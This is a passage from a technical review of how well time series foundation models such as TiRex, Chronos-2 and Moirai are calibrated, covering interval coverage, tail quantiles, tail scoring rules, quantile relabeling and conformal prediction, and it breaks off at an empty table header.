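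The later study includes Sundial and Chronos-T5, two weaker models with large errors. The earlier study covered only five quantile models, and these two were not among them. The later study's per-step measure also counts errors that the earlier study's measure can miss. Both differences make the later study's overall results worse, but they do not imply that TiRex or Chronos-Bolt is worse than Adler and colleagues found.

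Datasets with many repeated values are one reason that neither average precisely measures how far the models are from a perfect forecast. One GIFT-Eval dataset records sales of car parts, and 79% of its values are zero. A forecaster who correctly gave zero a probability of 79% every time would have a PCE of at least 0.30. Moirai 1.1 Large had a pooled PCE of only 0.038 on this dataset, partly because some of its lower quantiles were negative, so no outcome fell at or below them. A small PCE on such data is therefore not good evidence that a model is calibrated. Only four of the 55 configurations have a single number that makes up more than 40% of their values, so this effect is unlikely to explain the overall results.

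The two claims are therefore compatible. The best foundation models are reasonably well calibrated on many datasets, and they seem better calibrated than a network trained on a short history. But a PCE of 0.05 is not negligible, and someone who applies a model to a new dataset doesn't know in advance whether it will be one of the difficult ones.

### Other tests of interval coverage

In two further studies, several models' 80% intervals contained close to 80% of the actual values on average. *Foundation or Formula?* tested 12-step forecasts on series simulated from nine processes. *$t_0$* compared its own model with three competitors on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks.

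| Model | Simulated series | 12 GIFT-Eval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 81.4% | – |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 81.2% | – |
| TiRex | 84.2% | 79.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 83.4% | – |
| Chronos-2 | 78.9% | 74.4% |
| Toto 1 | – | 78.3% |
| $t_0$ | – | 79.8% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 79.4% | – |

These averages look better than the PCE results because datasets with too much coverage offset those with too little. For example, TimesFM-3's overall coverage on the simulated series was 81.4%, but its coverage for individual combinations of process and series length ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Across these combinations, its coverage differed from 80% by an average of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for automatic ARIMA. This advantage is much smaller than the one Adler and colleagues reported for other foundation models over ARIMA.

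Because the series are simulated, no model could have seen them in training. But the nine processes are simpler than most real data, and some are exactly the kind that ARIMA assumes. On short series of 24 values, the classical methods' intervals contained too few outcomes. With 96 or more values, their average coverage was at least 80%. A pretrained model's advantage in calibration may therefore be largest when there is little history to fit.

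Model developers report mixed results. On all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, the 80% intervals of $t_0$ contained 78.4% of outcomes, while those of the small model in *TinyCast* (2026) contained 68.0%. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) reports that TabPFN-TS's intervals, especially the narrower ones, often contained too few outcomes on electricity prices, solar power and air quality. The paper's own model was better calibrated, most clearly on electricity prices.

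Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos-2 was the best calibrated model in 23 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks. They tested wider intervals than the November study and the $t_0$ report did, from 90% to 98%. They also compared Chronos-2 only with models that can predict such extreme quantiles, which excludes models limited to the nine deciles. These differences may explain why Chronos-2 had a middling PCE in the November study and 74.4% coverage in the $t_0$ report. Chronos-2 could be better calibrated at the edges of its distribution than in the middle.

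Most of these tests give the model only the past of the series it has to forecast. Some newer models also accept other inputs, such as a weather forecast for predicting electricity demand, and can rely on them too much. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) compares inputs that were unreliable throughout with inputs that were accurate in the past but became unreliable over the forecast period. In the second case, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and $t_0$ gave narrower intervals that contained fewer outcomes. This is understandable, since the context contained no sign that the inputs would get worse, but good coverage in past tests does not guarantee good coverage when input quality suddenly drops.

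### The benchmark from Nicosia and the University of Cyprus

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six models on vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, Polish electricity data and the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The first two datasets are recent, so the models are less likely to have been trained on them. For each model, the study measured the difference between the share of outcomes outside its 80% interval and the expected 20%.

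TiRex and Chronos-2 were the most reliable. On the traffic data, their coverage stayed within 6 percentage points of 80% at every horizon. TimesFM and Moirai 2 were almost perfectly calibrated at 10 steps, but at 1,800 steps their 80% intervals contained only about 7% and 24% of outcomes (errors of 0.73 and 0.56). Sundial was badly overconfident on the electricity and stock data, with errors of about 0.45 and more than 0.50. Its coverage on the electricity data was therefore about 35%, consistent with the 40% in the November study.

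The figures at 1,800 steps are uncertain because the traffic series is only long enough for two test windows at that horizon. But the pattern agrees with the feedback experiment. TimesFM and Moirai 2 repeatedly use their own forecasts as input, whereas TiRex avoids this and Chronos-2 can predict 1,024 steps at once.

Michael and colleagues instead attribute the results to architecture. They argue that TiRex's recurrent network, which updates an internal memory as it reads the series, gives more reliable uncertainty estimates than transformers that process a series in patches. But Chronos-2 is a transformer that uses patches, and it did nearly as well as TiRex. They describe Chronos-2 as a model that turns values into discrete tokens, but that description fits the original Chronos, not Chronos-2.

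Toto was another exception, with a coverage error of only 0.07 at 1,800 steps even though it uses feedback. Michael and colleagues credit its mixture of Student's t distributions, but that explanation is less convincing because quantile and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated in the head-swap experiment. It is at least as plausible that Toto did well because it feeds back random draws, the method that worked better in the long-forecast experiment.

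### Does quantile training produce calibration?

Adler and colleagues suggest that time series foundation models avoid the overconfidence often found in image and language models because they are trained with a loss that rewards calibration. Pinball loss, which is used to train quantile models, is one such loss. If the share of training outcomes at or below a model's forecasts of the τ quantile is less than τ, raising all of those forecasts by a small amount reduces the loss. If the share is greater than τ, lowering them reduces it. A quantile model that has fully minimized its loss and can shift its forecasts in this way is therefore calibrated on average over its training data.

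But this guarantee does not extend to new data, so a network can learn the correct quantiles for a small training set and still predict the wrong ones for later values. Adler and colleagues chose a quantile loss over a normal distribution for N-BEATS on all six datasets, and its PCE still ranged from 0.061 to 0.242. Michael and colleagues trained a small PatchTST network with a quantile loss, using only a short stretch of history for each forecast. It was among the most overconfident models in their study, with a coverage error of 0.70 on the traffic data at 1,800 steps.

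A model can be well calibrated without being trained on a quantile loss. Moirai 1.1 and Moirai-MoE were trained by maximizing likelihood, and their pooled PCE was about the same as that of TiRex and Chronos-Bolt. In the head-swap experiment, the Student's t and mixture heads were as well calibrated as the quantile heads. TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 predict quantiles but had higher PCE than the Moirai models. The normal head's poor calibration shows that training on a proper scoring rule is not enough if the predicted distribution has the wrong shape.

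Image and language models also usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the log score and therefore a proper scoring rule. If a proper loss were sufficient, they should be calibrated too. The calibration of time series models more likely comes from a combination of a suitable loss, a flexible distribution and training data varied enough to resemble the new series. The studies provide some support for each part, but none varied the amount or diversity of the pretraining data, so the importance of that data remains a conjecture.

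The guarantee applies only to the average, even on the training data. Too much coverage in calm periods can offset too little in volatile ones, unless the model can distinguish the two from the context.

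## Are they reliable in volatile periods, at extreme values and in the tails?

A model can have perfect average coverage and still fail when its users most need it. Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on four days out of five and 3 on the remaining day. A model gives the same 80% interval every day, from 1.63 below its forecast to 1.63 above it. The interval contains 89.7% of outcomes on calm days and 41.3% on volatile ones, and

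0.8 × 89.7% + 0.2 × 41.3% = 80%

The correct interval would extend 1.28 in each direction on calm days and 3.84 on volatile ones. The interval score shows the problem, averaging 5.82 for the fixed interval and 4.91 for the correct ones, but average coverage doesn't.

### Volatile periods

*Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling*, a paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, reports that on four real datasets the prediction intervals of several foundation models contained too few outcomes in high-volatility periods, although their average coverage was close to nominal. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, apparently a fuller version of the same work, tested Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5.

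Cho and Matteson's main example is the daily number of rentals from Capital Bikeshare, a bike-sharing scheme. All three models made their largest errors in summer, when demand peaks. The coverage of the 80% intervals, measured over 100 consecutive forecasts at a time, rose and fell with the seasons and dropped below 60% in some periods.

A single dip of this size could be chance, because the forecasts extend up to 16 days ahead and overlap, so their errors may not be independent. With 100 independent forecasts, coverage has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 60% would be five standard errors too low, but the standard error would be 16 points if hits and misses came in blocks of 16. The seasonal pattern is more convincing than the depth of the dip, because anyone can identify summer before seeing the errors.

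Cho and Matteson also calculate how far local coverage typically is from its nominal level. On one of the datasets, this distance was 7 to 8 percentage points for all three models when forecasting one to four steps ahead. Chance alone would produce about 4 points with windows of 100 independent forecasts, so the distance is moderately larger than chance alone would explain. The dips below 60% are the extreme cases.

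### High and low forecasts

Errors made when a model predicts high values can also cancel those made when it predicts low ones. The quantile-conditioned error prevents this by checking coverage separately for different values of the predicted quantile. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports this error for 14 models on 55 dataset configurations. The table shows one size from each model family. The third column shows how much the quantile-conditioned error exceeds the per-step error after subtracting estimation noise.

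| Model | Per-step PCE | Quantile-conditioned error | Increase without noise | Datasets with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.017 | 69% |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.015 | 57% |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.018 | 69% |
| Moirai-MoE Base | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.019 | 76% |
| Moirai 1.1 Large | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 82% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.012 | 63% |
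| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.101 | 0.125 | 0.006 | 45% |
| Chronos-T5 Base | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.008 | 49% |
| Sundial | 0.168 | 0.196 | 0.009 | 49% |

The first seven models have nearly the same quantile-conditioned error, although their pooled PCE ranges from 0.048 to 0.074. Moirai 1.1 Large has the lowest pooled PCE of all 14 models but also the largest increase from pooled to quantile-conditioned error, so some of its apparent advantage came from errors that canceled out when pooled. Chronos-T5 and Sundial have large errors but small increases, so their miscalibration is mostly the same for high and low forecasts.

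The raw figures overstate the problem, because noise accounts for about half of the average increase over the per-step error on the datasets where the study could estimate the noise. The increase was still statistically significant in 65% of the model-dataset pairs that the study could test, and in 69% of those with at least 50 forecast windows. If coverage did not depend on the predicted value, about 5% would be significant by chance. Differences in scale between series are not the main cause, since the raw increase fell only from 0.026 to 0.023 when the study rescaled each predicted quantile by the mean and spread of its context.

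On hourly air pollution, Moirai-Small looked well calibrated overall, with a pooled PCE of 0.015, but it was poorly calibrated when it predicted high or low levels. About 10% of outcomes should fall below a predicted 10% quantile. When that quantile was among the highest fifth of the model's predictions, 27% did, and when it was among the lowest fifth, only 2% did. The model was too confident that pollution peaks would last.

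Chronos-T5-Small forecast Seattle traffic speeds at five-minute intervals, with a pooled PCE of 0.031. When it predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile instead of the expected 10%, so traffic cleared more often than forecast. It also underestimated the risk of sudden slowdowns. When its 10% quantile was high, 22% of speeds fell below it, so a courier who used that quantile as a cautious estimate would travel more slowly than estimated more than twice as often as planned.

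Other models and datasets show the same pattern in a milder form. Each figure in the next table should be 10%.

| Model and data | Below the 10% quantile when it is low / high | Above the 90% quantile when it is low / high |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 Base, daily electricity use | 8% / 17% | 14% / 5% |
| TiRex, weekly electricity use | 6% / 12% | 11% / 4% |
| TabPFN-TS, hourly M4 series | 6% / 15% | 17% / 10% |
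| Moirai-MoE Base, quarterly M4 series | 6% / 12% | 12% / 6% |

In all these cases, high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low. Random forecast errors are enough to cause this. Suppose the correct center of the distribution varies from week to week, outcomes vary around that center, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model estimates the center with an independent random error of variance 0.5. If its forecast distribution has a standard deviation of √1.5 ≈ 1.22, which allows for this error, every quantile has exactly the right coverage on average.

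An unusually high estimate is likely to be too high. When the model's estimate is 1.4 of its own standard deviations above average, about 19% of outcomes fall below the model's 10% quantile. When the estimate is equally far below average, only 3% do. To correct this, the model would have to move each estimate a third of the way back to the average. A model trained on many kinds of series may have no good way to determine how far to move its forecasts for a new series.

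The pattern may be less consistent than it looks. The study chose these examples because they combined a small average error with a significant increase, and isotonic regression could miss the opposite pattern, in which forecasts are too cautious, as when a model underestimates every peak.

### Beyond the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles

Most of this evidence concerns the nine deciles, but many decisions depend on rarer events. Adler and colleagues check the tails only at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles and leave levels such as 0.001 and 0.999 to future work. YingLong, whose intervals were often too narrow, did relatively badly in this check, while the models without a clear bias had very small errors.

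*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* tested four models on 42 configurations, at levels from 1% to 99%. It used Chronos-2's own quantiles and drew 500 samples from each of the other three. The table shows the average absolute difference between nominal and observed coverage at each future step.

| Model | 1% | 5% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Moirai 1.1 Base | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
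| Chronos-T5 Small | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| Sundial | 0.154 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.128 |

Sundial and Chronos-T5 clearly performed badly. Sundial's error of 0.154 at the 1% level means that roughly 15% of outcomes fell below a value that it predicted only 1% would fall below. Across both tails, more than a quarter of outcomes fell outside its 98% intervals.

The study concludes that the errors of Chronos-2 and Moirai shrink towards the tails. This is true in absolute terms but is weak evidence of their quality. Their average error at the 1% quantile is 0.010, as large as the probability itself. A model that always set this quantile so low that no observation fell below it would have the same error. The quantiles of Chronos-2 and Moirai could be much too low on some datasets and much too high on others. Part of the error is also noise, since even a perfect 1% quantile would have an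 expected error of about 0.004 with 300 independent forecasts.

Finance offers a more direct test because banks have to forecast value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. At the 1% level, this is the negative of the 0.01 quantile of the daily return. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) compared TimesFM with classical volatility models and with quantiles of past returns. According to *Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?* (Jheng, Tak and colleagues, 2026), TimesFM performed poorly in that comparison on the S&P 100 without additional training.

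One study tested Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2 on five stock indices and five exchange rates from Central and Eastern Europe, over about 2,000 trading days from 2018 to 2025. Chronos-2 reached the "green zone" of the banking supervisors' traffic-light test in 90% of cases, as often as GJR-GARCH, a classical model that estimates volatility from recent returns.

However, this only partly tests the foundation models, because the tail comes largely from an assumed distribution. Jheng and colleagues fitted a Student's t distribution to nine quantiles from Chronos-2 and TimesFM, then read the 1% and 2.5% quantiles from the fitted curve. Chronos-2 predicts a 1% quantile itself, but they did not use it. They also describe Moirai 2 as drawing samples from a mixture distribution, which is true of Moirai 1 but not Moirai 2.

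The traffic-light test is also lenient. In its standard form, a model passes (is in the green zone) if losses exceed its 1% threshold on at most 4 of 250 days. A correct model passes about 89% of the time, but a model whose losses exceed the threshold 2% of the time still passes about 44% of the time. The test doesn't penalize overestimating risk, so a model that predicts enormous losses every day always passes.

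Electricity price models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how well they forecast extreme prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared a neural network trained to predict quantiles with a quantile regression forest, which builds its forecasts from prices in the training data. The two models' CRPS differed by only 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. But for prices above £200 per megawatt-hour, the network's 90% intervals contained 12% of outcomes, while the forest's contained 71%. Agrawal and O'Sullivan explain that the forest retained past price spikes, while the network learned a smooth upper tail. Foundation models also learn smooth functions from data, so they might have the same weakness, but the study did not test any.

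### How to score forecasts of extremes

Scoring forecasts only when an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration, as does checking coverage only on price spikes. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. For the spare part with rare large orders, weekly demand is 0, 100 or 1,000 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities, while an alarmist gives 1,000 a probability of 0.5 every week. If a company scores only the weeks with a large order, the alarmist scores better than the honest forecaster, even though large orders arrive in only one week out of 20 on average.

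The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, use it with a threshold t that marks where extreme values begin:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, over all z from t upwards

The threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS integrated only over values above a threshold t. Outcomes below t still count, because the score then penalizes any probability that the forecaster gave to values above t. For a model that generates samples, the analyst replaces every sample and outcome below t with t and then computes the CRPS as usual.

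With a threshold of 100, the three forecasters have the following scores.

| Forecaster | Average in weeks with a large order | Average over all weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 812.25 | 42.75 |
| Leaves out large orders | 900 | 45.00 |
| Alarmist | 225 | 225 |

The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper because it adds up Brier scores for fixed events, and each Brier score is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because it ignores differences between forecasts below the threshold. More generally, an analyst can multiply the squared gap by any non-negative weight that depends only on z.

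Weighting only partly fixes the CRPS's weakness in the tail. Leaving out the large orders raises the threshold-weighted score by only 5%, compared with 3% for the ordinary CRPS. Comparing forecasters on rare events also requires a lot of data. In a year of weekly forecasts, there is a 26% chance of seeing at most one large order, in which case the forecaster who leaves out the large orders has the better average score.

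Weather forecasters have far more data. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI weather models with a physics-based one on about 20 million pairs of forecasts and observations for each variable and forecast horizon. The models' ranking was largely the same across thresholds, including those for record-breaking events. The three public benchmarks for time series foundation models don't use a threshold-weighted score, and their nine deciles would not be enough to compute one for a threshold far out in the tail.

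The threshold in a tail score must not depend on the forecast. *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network for series with extreme jumps and evaluates it with a "Tail-CRPS", which integrates the squared gap below the forecast's own 0.1 quantile and above its 0.9 quantile. A forecaster can therefore move these limits outward by reporting a wider distribution, so that fewer outcomes fall in the scored region.

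The effect is large. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster knows the mean but can report any standard deviation. The table compares the expected Tail-CRPS with that of a proper version whose limits are fixed at the true 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles.

| Reported standard deviation | Limits set by the forecast | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.299 | 0.094 |
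| 1 (correct) | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.148 |

Doubling the standard deviation cuts the faulty score by 85%. The best strategy is to report slightly more than twice the true value.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score, Tail-CRPS, is not strictly proper and that a model can get a better (lower) score by widening its forecasts. They defend it because all methods are scored by the same rule, but that rule can still give an advantage to methods that produce wider distributions, and DeepLévy is designed to predict heavier tails. DeepLévy had the best Tail-CRPS, 0.461 against 0.479 for a mixture of Student's t distributions, but a worse ordinary CRPS, 0.293 against 0.266.

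DeepLévy may still have the better tails. Its 0.995 quantile was above 97.6% of outcomes, compared with 96.5% for the mixture, so it was closer to the nominal 99.5% without being too high. But the two real datasets in this test contain only periods that Yang and colleagues selected for their extreme values. This brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because the selection favors models that always predict extremes.

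## Can miscalibration be corrected after training?

Users who cannot retrain a foundation model can still compare its past forecasts with the outcomes and use the comparison to correct later forecasts. Relabeling changes the probability attached to each predicted quantile, while conformal prediction adjusts the ends of a predicted interval or puts an interval around a point forecast.

### Relabeling quantiles

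Suppose 80% of past outcomes fell at or below a model's 0.9 quantile, and 90% fell at or below its 0.97 quantile. A user who wants a value that demand exceeds 10% of the time should then take the model's 0.97 quantile. In general, let c(t) be the share of past outcomes at or below the predicted t quantile, pooled over all future steps. For a requested level τ, relabeling finds the level g(τ) at which

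c(g(τ)) = τ

and returns the model's g(τ) quantile. A higher quantile never covers fewer outcomes than a lower one, so the corrected quantiles stay in order.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* illustrates correction after training with Chronos-2's forecasts of daily traffic in Seattle. In the earliest forecast windows, 5% of outcomes fell at or below the model's 0.021 quantile and 95% at or below its 0.975 quantile. On later outcomes, the model's original 90% intervals, which run from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile, had only 77% coverage. Using the 0.021 and 0.975 quantiles as endpoints instead raised coverage to 91%.

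This worked because Chronos-2 predicts quantiles as extreme as 0.01 and 0.99. Suppose a model predicts only the nine deciles, and 20% of outcomes fall below its 0.1 quantile and 20% above its 0.9 quantile. Its widest interval then covers 60% of outcomes, so relabeling the quantiles cannot produce an interval that covers 80%.

Applying the correction beyond the fitted levels is risky too. The study fitted several methods to the deciles predicted by four models and then applied them to the 1% quantile, where the average gap between stated and observed coverage was 0.077 without correction. Isotonic recalibration, which measures the coverage at each fitted level and interpolates between levels, increased the gap to 0.103 because its correction is constant outside the fitted range. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, reduced it to 0.039. When the fit included the tail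 levels, isotonic recalibration did best, with a gap of 0.019.

### What a single correction cannot fix

The same study proves a theorem about relabeling with one map for all future steps. If the pooled coverage c(t) has no jumps, some map removes the pooled error completely. But for every map,

per-step error after relabeling ≥ ½ · (per-step error − pooled error)

where both errors on the right belong to the original forecast. Their difference is the horizon gap, the amount of error that cancels when the steps are pooled.

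In the earlier example, the 0.9 quantile covers 98% of outcomes at step 1 and 82% at step 2, so the horizon gap is 8 percentage points. Relabeling a higher quantile as the 0.9 quantile might raise coverage to 99% at step 1 and 90% at step 2. That would reduce the per-step error to 4.5 points but raise pooled coverage to 94.5%, which is too high. The per-step error could fall to 4 points, half the horizon gap, only if coverage at step 1 did not rise.

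The proof follows the same reasoning. At a given quantile level, one sum is the total excess coverage over the steps that cover too much, and the other is the total shortfall over the steps that cover too little. The smaller sum is the amount that cancels, and the horizon gap is twice that amount divided by the number of steps. A single map moves coverage in the same direction at every step. Moving it up leaves at least the whole excess, and moving it down leaves at least the whole shortfall. Either way, at least the smaller sum remains, which is half the gap when divided by the number of steps.

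For example, Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle have large errors at different hours that almost cancel out, and relabeling increased their per-step error on the later windows from 0.105 to 0.117. A separate map for each step would avoid the limit, but with a 48-step horizon, each map would be fitted to only one forty-eighth of the outcomes. The study leaves such methods to future work.

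The theorem also shows that relabeling can increase the quantile-conditioned error by almost 0.5. In the example that proves this, the model predicts the same median in two situations, although nearly all outcomes fall below it in one and nearly all above it in the other. Grouping forecasts by predicted value puts the two situations in the same group, so their errors cancel. Relabeling makes the predicted values differ, which separates the situations and reveals the errors. Coverage in each situation barely changes, so the relabeling mostly exposes an existing problem.

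### How much relabeling helped

The study tested relabeling on 14 models and 42 GIFT-Eval configurations. For each series, it fitted the correction on the earliest 20% of the forecast windows and evaluated it on the rest. Eleven configurations have only one window per series, so for those it fitted the correction on 20% of the series instead. The table shows how isotonic recalibration changed each error for one model size from each family.

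| Model | Pooled error | Per-step error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 Base | −62% | −39% | −32% |
| Sundial | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TabPFN-TS | −21% | −11% | −10% |
| Moirai-MoE Base | −20% | −6% | −6% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Moirai 1.1 Large | −12% | −1% | −2% |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | −12% | −4% | −5% |
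| All 14 models | −37% | −19% | −15% |

Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM 2.5 improved most because much of their error was the same at all steps and for high and low forecasts, and a single map can remove that kind of error. These models also strongly influence the overall figures because their initial errors were the largest. For the median model, the pooled error fell by about 20% and the per-step error by only about 8%, so someone who already uses TiRex or Chronos-Bolt can expect a modest improvement.

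Relabeling also carries some risk, since it improved the per-step error for only 62% of the model-dataset pairs. Even picking the best of the four methods for each pair after seeing the test results would have raised that share to just 63%.

Changes over time explain more of the failures. Drawing the calibration windows at random, rather than from the start of each series, reduced the pooled error by 67% instead of 37%, and 80% of pairs improved. Both versions use the same amount of data, but random windows are spread over the whole period, so they resemble the test windows more closely. A real user can calibrate only on past data, so the smaller figures are the relevant ones.

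### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction requires only a model's point forecasts and a record of its errors. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, use the simplest version, split conformal prediction:

1. Split the past data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Train the model on the training part.
3. Forecast the calibration part and record the absolute errors.
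4. Sort the n errors and take the one at position (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses.
5. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

A pretrained model does not need step 2, so all the data that it does not need as context can go into calibration.

Suppose a shop has nine past forecasts of weekly demand, with absolute errors of 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 30 units, and wants an 80% interval. Multiplying the number of errors plus one by 0.8 gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the interval extends on each side of the forecast by the eighth smallest error, which is 15. If the next forecast is 100, the interval runs from 85 to 115.

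*ARTEMIS* (2026), a paper on modeling financial markets, summarizes the argument behind this guarantee, which is based on ranks. If the new error comes from the same process as the nine old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the outcome lies inside the interval. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires at least 9 past errors for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval.

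Conformalized quantile regression uses the same method to correct a model's own quantiles. It records how far each past outcome fell outside the predicted interval, counting distances as negative for outcomes inside it. If the interval was 80 to 120, an outcome of 127 gives 7 and an outcome of 100 gives −20. The method then moves both ends of the interval by the appropriate quantile of these distances. Intervals that were wider on uncertain days stay wider, but every interval changes by the same number of units.

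### When past errors are not like future ones

The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Time series usually violate this assumption. Errors from a mild spring poorly predict those from a heat wave, and errors often grow with the forecast horizon.

Achour and colleagues tested split conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target on four datasets, using versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Lag-Llama. On hourly data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, with 93 days of history and a one-day horizon, Chronos-Bolt's intervals covered 91.3% of outcomes and were 27% narrower than LightGBM's, which covered 89.0%. LightGBM had to use most of the same history for training. The comparison supports the paper's main argument that pretrained models are useful for conformal prediction when data is scarce.

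With a full year of history, however, coverage fell to 86.3% for Chronos-Bolt and 82.7% for the original Chronos. At a three-day horizon, they covered 83.8% and 81.7%. Achour and colleagues attribute the missed targets to the lack of exchangeability. This is plausible because a year of calibration data includes seasons unlike the days to be forecast. But each result comes from only 20 test windows, and errors within the same day are probably correlated, so part of the shortfall could be chance.

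The experiment also uses the same interval width for every step of the horizon. If errors grow with the horizon, early steps get too much coverage and late ones too little, as with a single relabeling map. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a version that calculates a separate width for each step.

Adaptive versions try to keep up with changes over time. *ARTEMIS* uses only the most recent errors, in a window that moves forward with the series. Another method, adaptive conformal inference, changes the target after each outcome:

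α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − miss_t)

Here α is the desired share of misses, α_t is the share used to build the current interval, miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.008, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.002. These changes cancel out when one outcome in five is a miss.

Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives

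average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

If the method uses an infinitely wide interval whenever α_t reaches zero, α_t cannot fall far below zero. Starting from α₁ = 0.2, the miss rate after 1,000 forecasts is therefore at most about 22%, however the series behaves. This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it still applies only to the average. Agrawal and O'Sullivan review several successful applications of adaptive methods to electricity prices, including one in which coverage rose from 52% to the nominal 90%.

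### Remedies for volatile periods

*Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* tested adaptive conformal prediction and GARCH, a classical model of changing variance, as remedies for low coverage in volatile periods. It reports that modeling the variance directly gave markedly better conditional calibration on four real datasets.

The simplest GARCH model calculates the variance of the next forecast error from the latest error e and the previous variance:

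σ²_{t+1} = ω + a · e²_t + b · σ²_t

Cho and Matteson point out that the squared error makes such a model react to a new shock immediately. For example, ω = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 give a long-run variance of 1. If the current variance is 1 and the error is 4, the next variance is 0.1 + 3.2 + 0.7 = 4, which doubles the interval's width. Adaptive conformal inference uses only the fact that the outcome fell outside the interval. With the settings above, it raises the target coverage from 80% to 80.8%, which widens the interval for normally distributed errors by about 2%. A larger γ would make it react faster, but would also make the intervals fluctuate more in calm periods.

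GARCH reacts only after the first large error, so it cannot anticipate a sudden shock. Its effect also fades at longer horizons. In the example, the predicted variance falls from 4 one day ahead to about 1.6 sixteen days ahead, by which point most of the widening is gone.

For price spikes, Agrawal and O'Sullivan found that combining models worked better than recalibrating them. Conformal recalibration restored average coverage of British electricity prices, but it did not improve the interval score and raised coverage of prices above £200 per megawatt-hour only to 19%. It failed on these spikes because it applied the same adjustment to every hour and had no information about when a spike was likely. A weighted combination of a neural network, a quantile regression forest and a linear benchmark model covered 65% of the prices above £200 without wider intervals. The forest alone had covered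 71%, so the combination kept most of the forest's coverage of spikes rather than improving on it, and it had a lower CRPS.

### Why coverage is not the probability of an event

Perez-Diaz and colleagues' objection that coverage is not the probability of an event applies even when coverage is guaranteed. Suppose the shop with the interval from 85 to 115 has 115 units in stock and wants to know how likely it is to run out. Under exchangeability, the chance that demand falls outside the interval is at most 20%. But the guarantee does not determine how this 20% is divided between demand above and below the interval, so the chance of running out could be anything from 0 to 20%. Even that range holds only on average over many weeks, and the chance could be much higher in the week before a holiday.

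Keeping the signs of the errors solves the first problem. For the warehouse's spare part, a forecast of the mean has an error of −40 in 60% of weeks and +60 in the rest. Adding these errors to the next forecast of 40 gives a demand of 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4, which is the true distribution.

Adding pooled past errors to a point forecast no longer works when the probabilities change from week to week. Suppose the chance of an order for 100 parts is 10% in half of the weeks and 70% in the other half, demand is otherwise zero, and a model correctly forecasts means of 10 and 70. The pooled errors are −10, +90, −70 and +30, with probabilities of 45%, 5%, 15% and 35%. Adding them to a forecast of 10 puts half of the probability on demands of −60 and 40, which never occur. A model that outputs a distribution could predict the 10% chance of an order directly.

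### Can added intervals match a model's own distribution?

*RareCP* (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It puts conformal intervals around the point forecasts of three foundation models and compares them with the models' own intervals, so each model's point forecasts are the same in both cases. The paper's own method, also called RareCP, trains a small network to find past occasions similar to the current one and takes quantiles of the signed errors on those occasions. The table shows the interval score for 80% intervals, divided by the standard deviation of the data, and lower scores are better.

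| Data and model | Split conformal | Adaptive conformal | RareCP | Model's own interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
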